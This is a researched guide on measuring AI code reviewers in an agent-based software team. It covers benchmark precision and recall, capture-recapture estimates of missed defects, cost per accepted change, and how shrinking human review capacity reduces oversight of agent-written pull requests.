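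Among 15 tools in March and April 2026, Cubic had the highest precision, at 75.5%, and OpenAI's Codex came fifth with 66.1%. CodeRabbit had the highest recall, but it raised only 49.9% of the issues that developers went on to address. Claude came fifth with 46.0%. A score combining precision and recall was nearly 28 points lower for pull requests of 1,000 lines or more than for those of up to 50 lines, so Marta should record the size of each change along with the result.

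An ignored finding isn't always wrong. The developer may already know about the problem, postpone it or fix it in a later pull request. Experts who examined 150 of the comments without seeing the developers' responses judged that 60.7% described real issues. The opposite error is also likely in a team of agents, because an implementer may accept a wrong finding and change code that was correct. Zhang and colleagues excluded pull requests opened by bots from their main results, so their figures don't show how often this happens.

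Marta therefore needs more than two categories. Suppose the reviewer produces 100 findings in a month.

| What happened | Findings |
|---|---|
| The code changed, and Owen agrees that the defect was real | 48 |
| Owen judged the finding wrong, whether or not the code changed | 24 |
| The defect was real but the team postponed it | 12 |
| Nobody judged it | 16 |

Only 48% of the findings led to a useful change, but between 60% and 76% were right, depending on how many of the 16 unjudged findings were right. If Owen doesn't have time to judge every finding, he can judge a random sample.

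A fixed list of known defects can also understate precision. In a second test by Zhang and colleagues, experts listed 136 issues in 50 pull requests, and the median commercial tool's precision was 44.5%. In 41 cases, at least three tools raised the same concern that wasn't on the list, and many of these were probably real defects that the experts had overlooked. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) reports lower precision on another test, 25% to 38% for its own system and 7% to 16% for Claude Code, but precision figures from different tests can't sensibly be compared.

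Commercial interests make the comparison harder. Zhang and colleagues cite a finding that every vendor that publishes a benchmark of review tools ranks first in it. Their own benchmark belongs to Martian, an AI company, and has one author each from Greptile and Augment, whose tools it ranks. It is therefore only partly independent, though more so than a vendor's test of its own product.

No one outside Anthropic has checked its account of its own use. Clinton reports that the share of pull requests receiving substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%, as the company gained confidence in the findings by requiring agents to write a proof of each one. These percentages measure how often the reviewers comment, and Clinton doesn't give the share of comments that were wrong. Cognition reports two bugs per pull request and also doesn't say what share of its findings were wrong.

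### Estimating how many defects nobody found

Neither method counts the defects that every reviewer missed. Capture-recapture can give a rough estimate of that number. Biologists use this technique to estimate animal populations. For example, they catch, mark and release some fish, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked.

Suppose reviewer A finds 30 real defects in a set of changes, reviewer B finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. B found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all defects, its 24 must be 60% of the total:

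total = 30 × 24 / 18 = 40

Together the two reviewers found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 different defects out of an estimated 40, so about 4 remain. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the total anywhere from 36 to about 45. Someone should remove false alarms from both lists before making the estimate, because those that only one reviewer raised make it too high.

The calculation assumes that B is as likely to find a defect that A missed as one that A found. This assumption fails when the reviewers tend to miss the same defects. If the changes contained another 20 defects that neither reviewer could see, their lists would not change and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60.

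Yang and colleagues describe one such blind spot. In a change to Selenium, a tool for testing websites, a condition didn't match the intended behavior given in both a code comment and the pull request's description, but every model accepted the code.

Their data also allow a check of the formula. Human reviewers had caught 500 of the 1,000 known bugs, Claude Opus 5 found 719, and 398 were found by both. The formula gives 500 × 719 / 398, or about 903, which is about 10% too low. For Song's pair of models, it gives 102 planted errors when there were 150, which is 32% too low. The two tests used different material, so the results aren't directly comparable, but Marta would do better to compare an agent's findings with Owen's than with another agent's. She should treat the resulting estimate as a minimum.

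### Following changes after the merge

Some missed defects show up later as reverts, bug fixes or customer complaints. Marta can use the blame method from the first test to trace each fix to the pull request that probably caused the bug, and the audit trail shows who reviewed that pull request. She should follow every change for the same period, perhaps 60 days, because defects in older changes have had more time to appear.

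Small teams need to collect these numbers for longer before drawing conclusions. If a team accepts 200 changes a month and reverts four on average, chance alone would produce eight or more reverts in about one month in 20.

The best long-term data come from He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*. They followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied the data but took no part in the analysis. In June 2025, its technology chief set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, while the share that were reverts fell slightly. After an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to make a bug fix than to add a new feature in the same repository.

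He et al. take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up. They had no incident records, and they matched changes to later fixes only by checking that the same person made both in the same repository within two weeks. This method would miss a bug that another developer fixed a month later.

A team can also run its current reviewer on the code changes that caused past incidents. Clinton reports that Anthropic's automated reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai incidents, though this is the company's own figure. A reviewer catches old bugs more easily if someone has since tuned it on them, so Marta should keep some incidents out of the reviewer's instructions and use them only for testing.

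### Checking that people still review

All of these results depend on whether reviews happen. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular GitHub repositories. They found no recorded review on 61.4% and only agents' reviews on another 22.7%. A person visibly took part in the remaining 15.9%.

People took part in 30.1% of agents' pull requests and 30.8% of human-written ones in the same repositories, so the low numbers above may not mean that people neglect agents' work in particular. But about 26% of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a test, compared with 1.6% on people's. Counting all human comments would therefore overstate oversight, because it would include instructions such as "fix the lint error". Duma and colleagues also didn't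 count an approval without a comment as a review, since they couldn't tell whether anyone had read the code.

Other studies report conflicting trends. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests without signs of AI use, and the median gap between the review rates for pull requests with and without such signs was 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. For "fleet operators", apparently developers who run many agents, the review rate fell below 30%, or to 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. The rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

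Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, found the opposite trend in another sample. The share of merged agent pull requests that no person reviewed fell from over half in mid-2025 towards 14% in early 2026, about the same as for people's changes. But agents' work got either more or less independent review than people's, depending on whether the developer who started the agent was counted as the reviewer or as the author. The shop's merge gate already treats whoever requested the work as its author.

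### The cost per accepted change

To find the cost of an accepted change, Marta adds up everything she spent in a month, including on changes that the team abandoned, and divides by the number accepted:

cost per accepted change = (S × w + V × r + M × h) / A

Here S is the number of changes submitted, and w is the cost of writing each one. V is the number of agent reviews, and r is the cost of each review. M is the number of minutes of human time, and h is the cost of each minute. A is the number of changes accepted.

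Suppose the implementers submit 240 changes and the team accepts 200. Each change costs $4 in tokens to write. Each review costs $2.97, the benchmark figure for Opus 5. Of the reviews, 192 are repeats after a repair. Human time costs $1 a minute.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Implementers | 240 × $4.00 | $960 |
| First reviews | 240 × $2.97 | $713 |
| Repeat reviews | 192 × $2.97 | $570 |
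| Owen's reviews | 240 × 10 minutes | $2,400 |
| Settling disputed findings | 60 × 5 minutes | $300 |
| Total | | $4,943 |

Each accepted change costs about $24.70, and more than half of that pays for human time. If the team later reverts four of the changes, the cost rises to $25.20 for each change that remains.

In April 2026, the company in He et al.'s data spent $856 per developer on Claude Code tokens, or about $19 per pull request. Since about 85% of pull requests were merged, the token cost was about $23 per merged change, excluding human time.

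Whether a stronger reviewer is worth its price depends on how many changes contain bugs and how serious the bugs are. In Yang and colleagues' test, Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs and the cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna found 55.9%, but Opus cost $2.35 more per review. If every change had one bug, 100 reviews by Opus would find 16 more bugs for an extra $235, or about $15 per additional bug. If only one change in ten had a bug, each additional bug would cost about $147 to find, which is cheap for a payment error but expensive for a misaligned button.

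Extra reviewers were a poor use of money in the same test. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a prompt that asked for more comprehensive findings raised the share of bugs found by 5.3 points at about the same cost. Combining five separate reviews gained 4.7 points at more than five times the cost. Three reviews by different models gained 2.5 points, while three by the same model gained 3.5, so mixing models didn't help here. But an orchestrator had merged the three reviews into one list and may have dropped findings that only one model made.

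Agent review doesn't necessarily save human time either. Yang and colleagues cite a controlled study in which expert developers who received AI-generated reviews found more minor issues, but no more serious ones, and took just as long. Studies disagree on whether AI-generated code goes through more rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code. A study by He and colleagues found no increase in rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. Marta should therefore measure how many minutes Owen spends on review before and after she introduces the reviewing agent.

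### When human reviewers become the limit

Suppose Owen sets aside two hours a day for review and each change takes him 10 minutes. He can review 12 changes a day. If the agents submit 15 a day, the queue grows by three a day, and after 20 working days he is 60 changes behind, which is five days of review.

Waiting times rise well before that point. In a standard queueing model with random arrivals and varying review times, a change waits on average for

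wait = s × u / (1 − u)

where s is the average review time and u is the share of Owen's capacity in use. At 10 changes a day the wait is 50 minutes of his reviewing time, and at 11 it is 110 minutes. One more ticket a day thus more than doubles the wait.

People under this pressure may review less carefully, which makes the queue look healthy. Agarwal and colleagues describe this mechanism in their main study, for which a language model coded a sample of 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads. They used the results to build a theory of 67 relationships, one of which is that a heavier load makes reviews shallower. The theory records practitioners' beliefs without testing them.

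Measurements by He and colleagues fit that belief. Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

| Measure | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per reviewer | 1 | 2.0 times as many |
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a human reviewer's written comment | 39% | 21% |
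| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled and accounted for nearly all the extra work.

The company's overall waiting times would have hidden the problem. The slowest tenth of all pull requests took at least 66 hours at the peak in 2025, and this figure then fell because more changes skipped careful human review. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth still took about 73 hours or more in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. Marta should therefore track waiting times separately for changes that Owen comments on, changes he approves silently and changes that only an agent reviews.

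Slow tests, or implementers that take hours to answer findings, can also slow the queue. To check whether human review is the limit, Marta can take over some of Owen's reviews for a week, choosing changes she didn't request. If the shop then accepts more changes a day, with no drop in written comments or in the share of planted bugs caught, human review was the limit. If the daily number stays the same, she should look at how long changes spend in tests and repairs.
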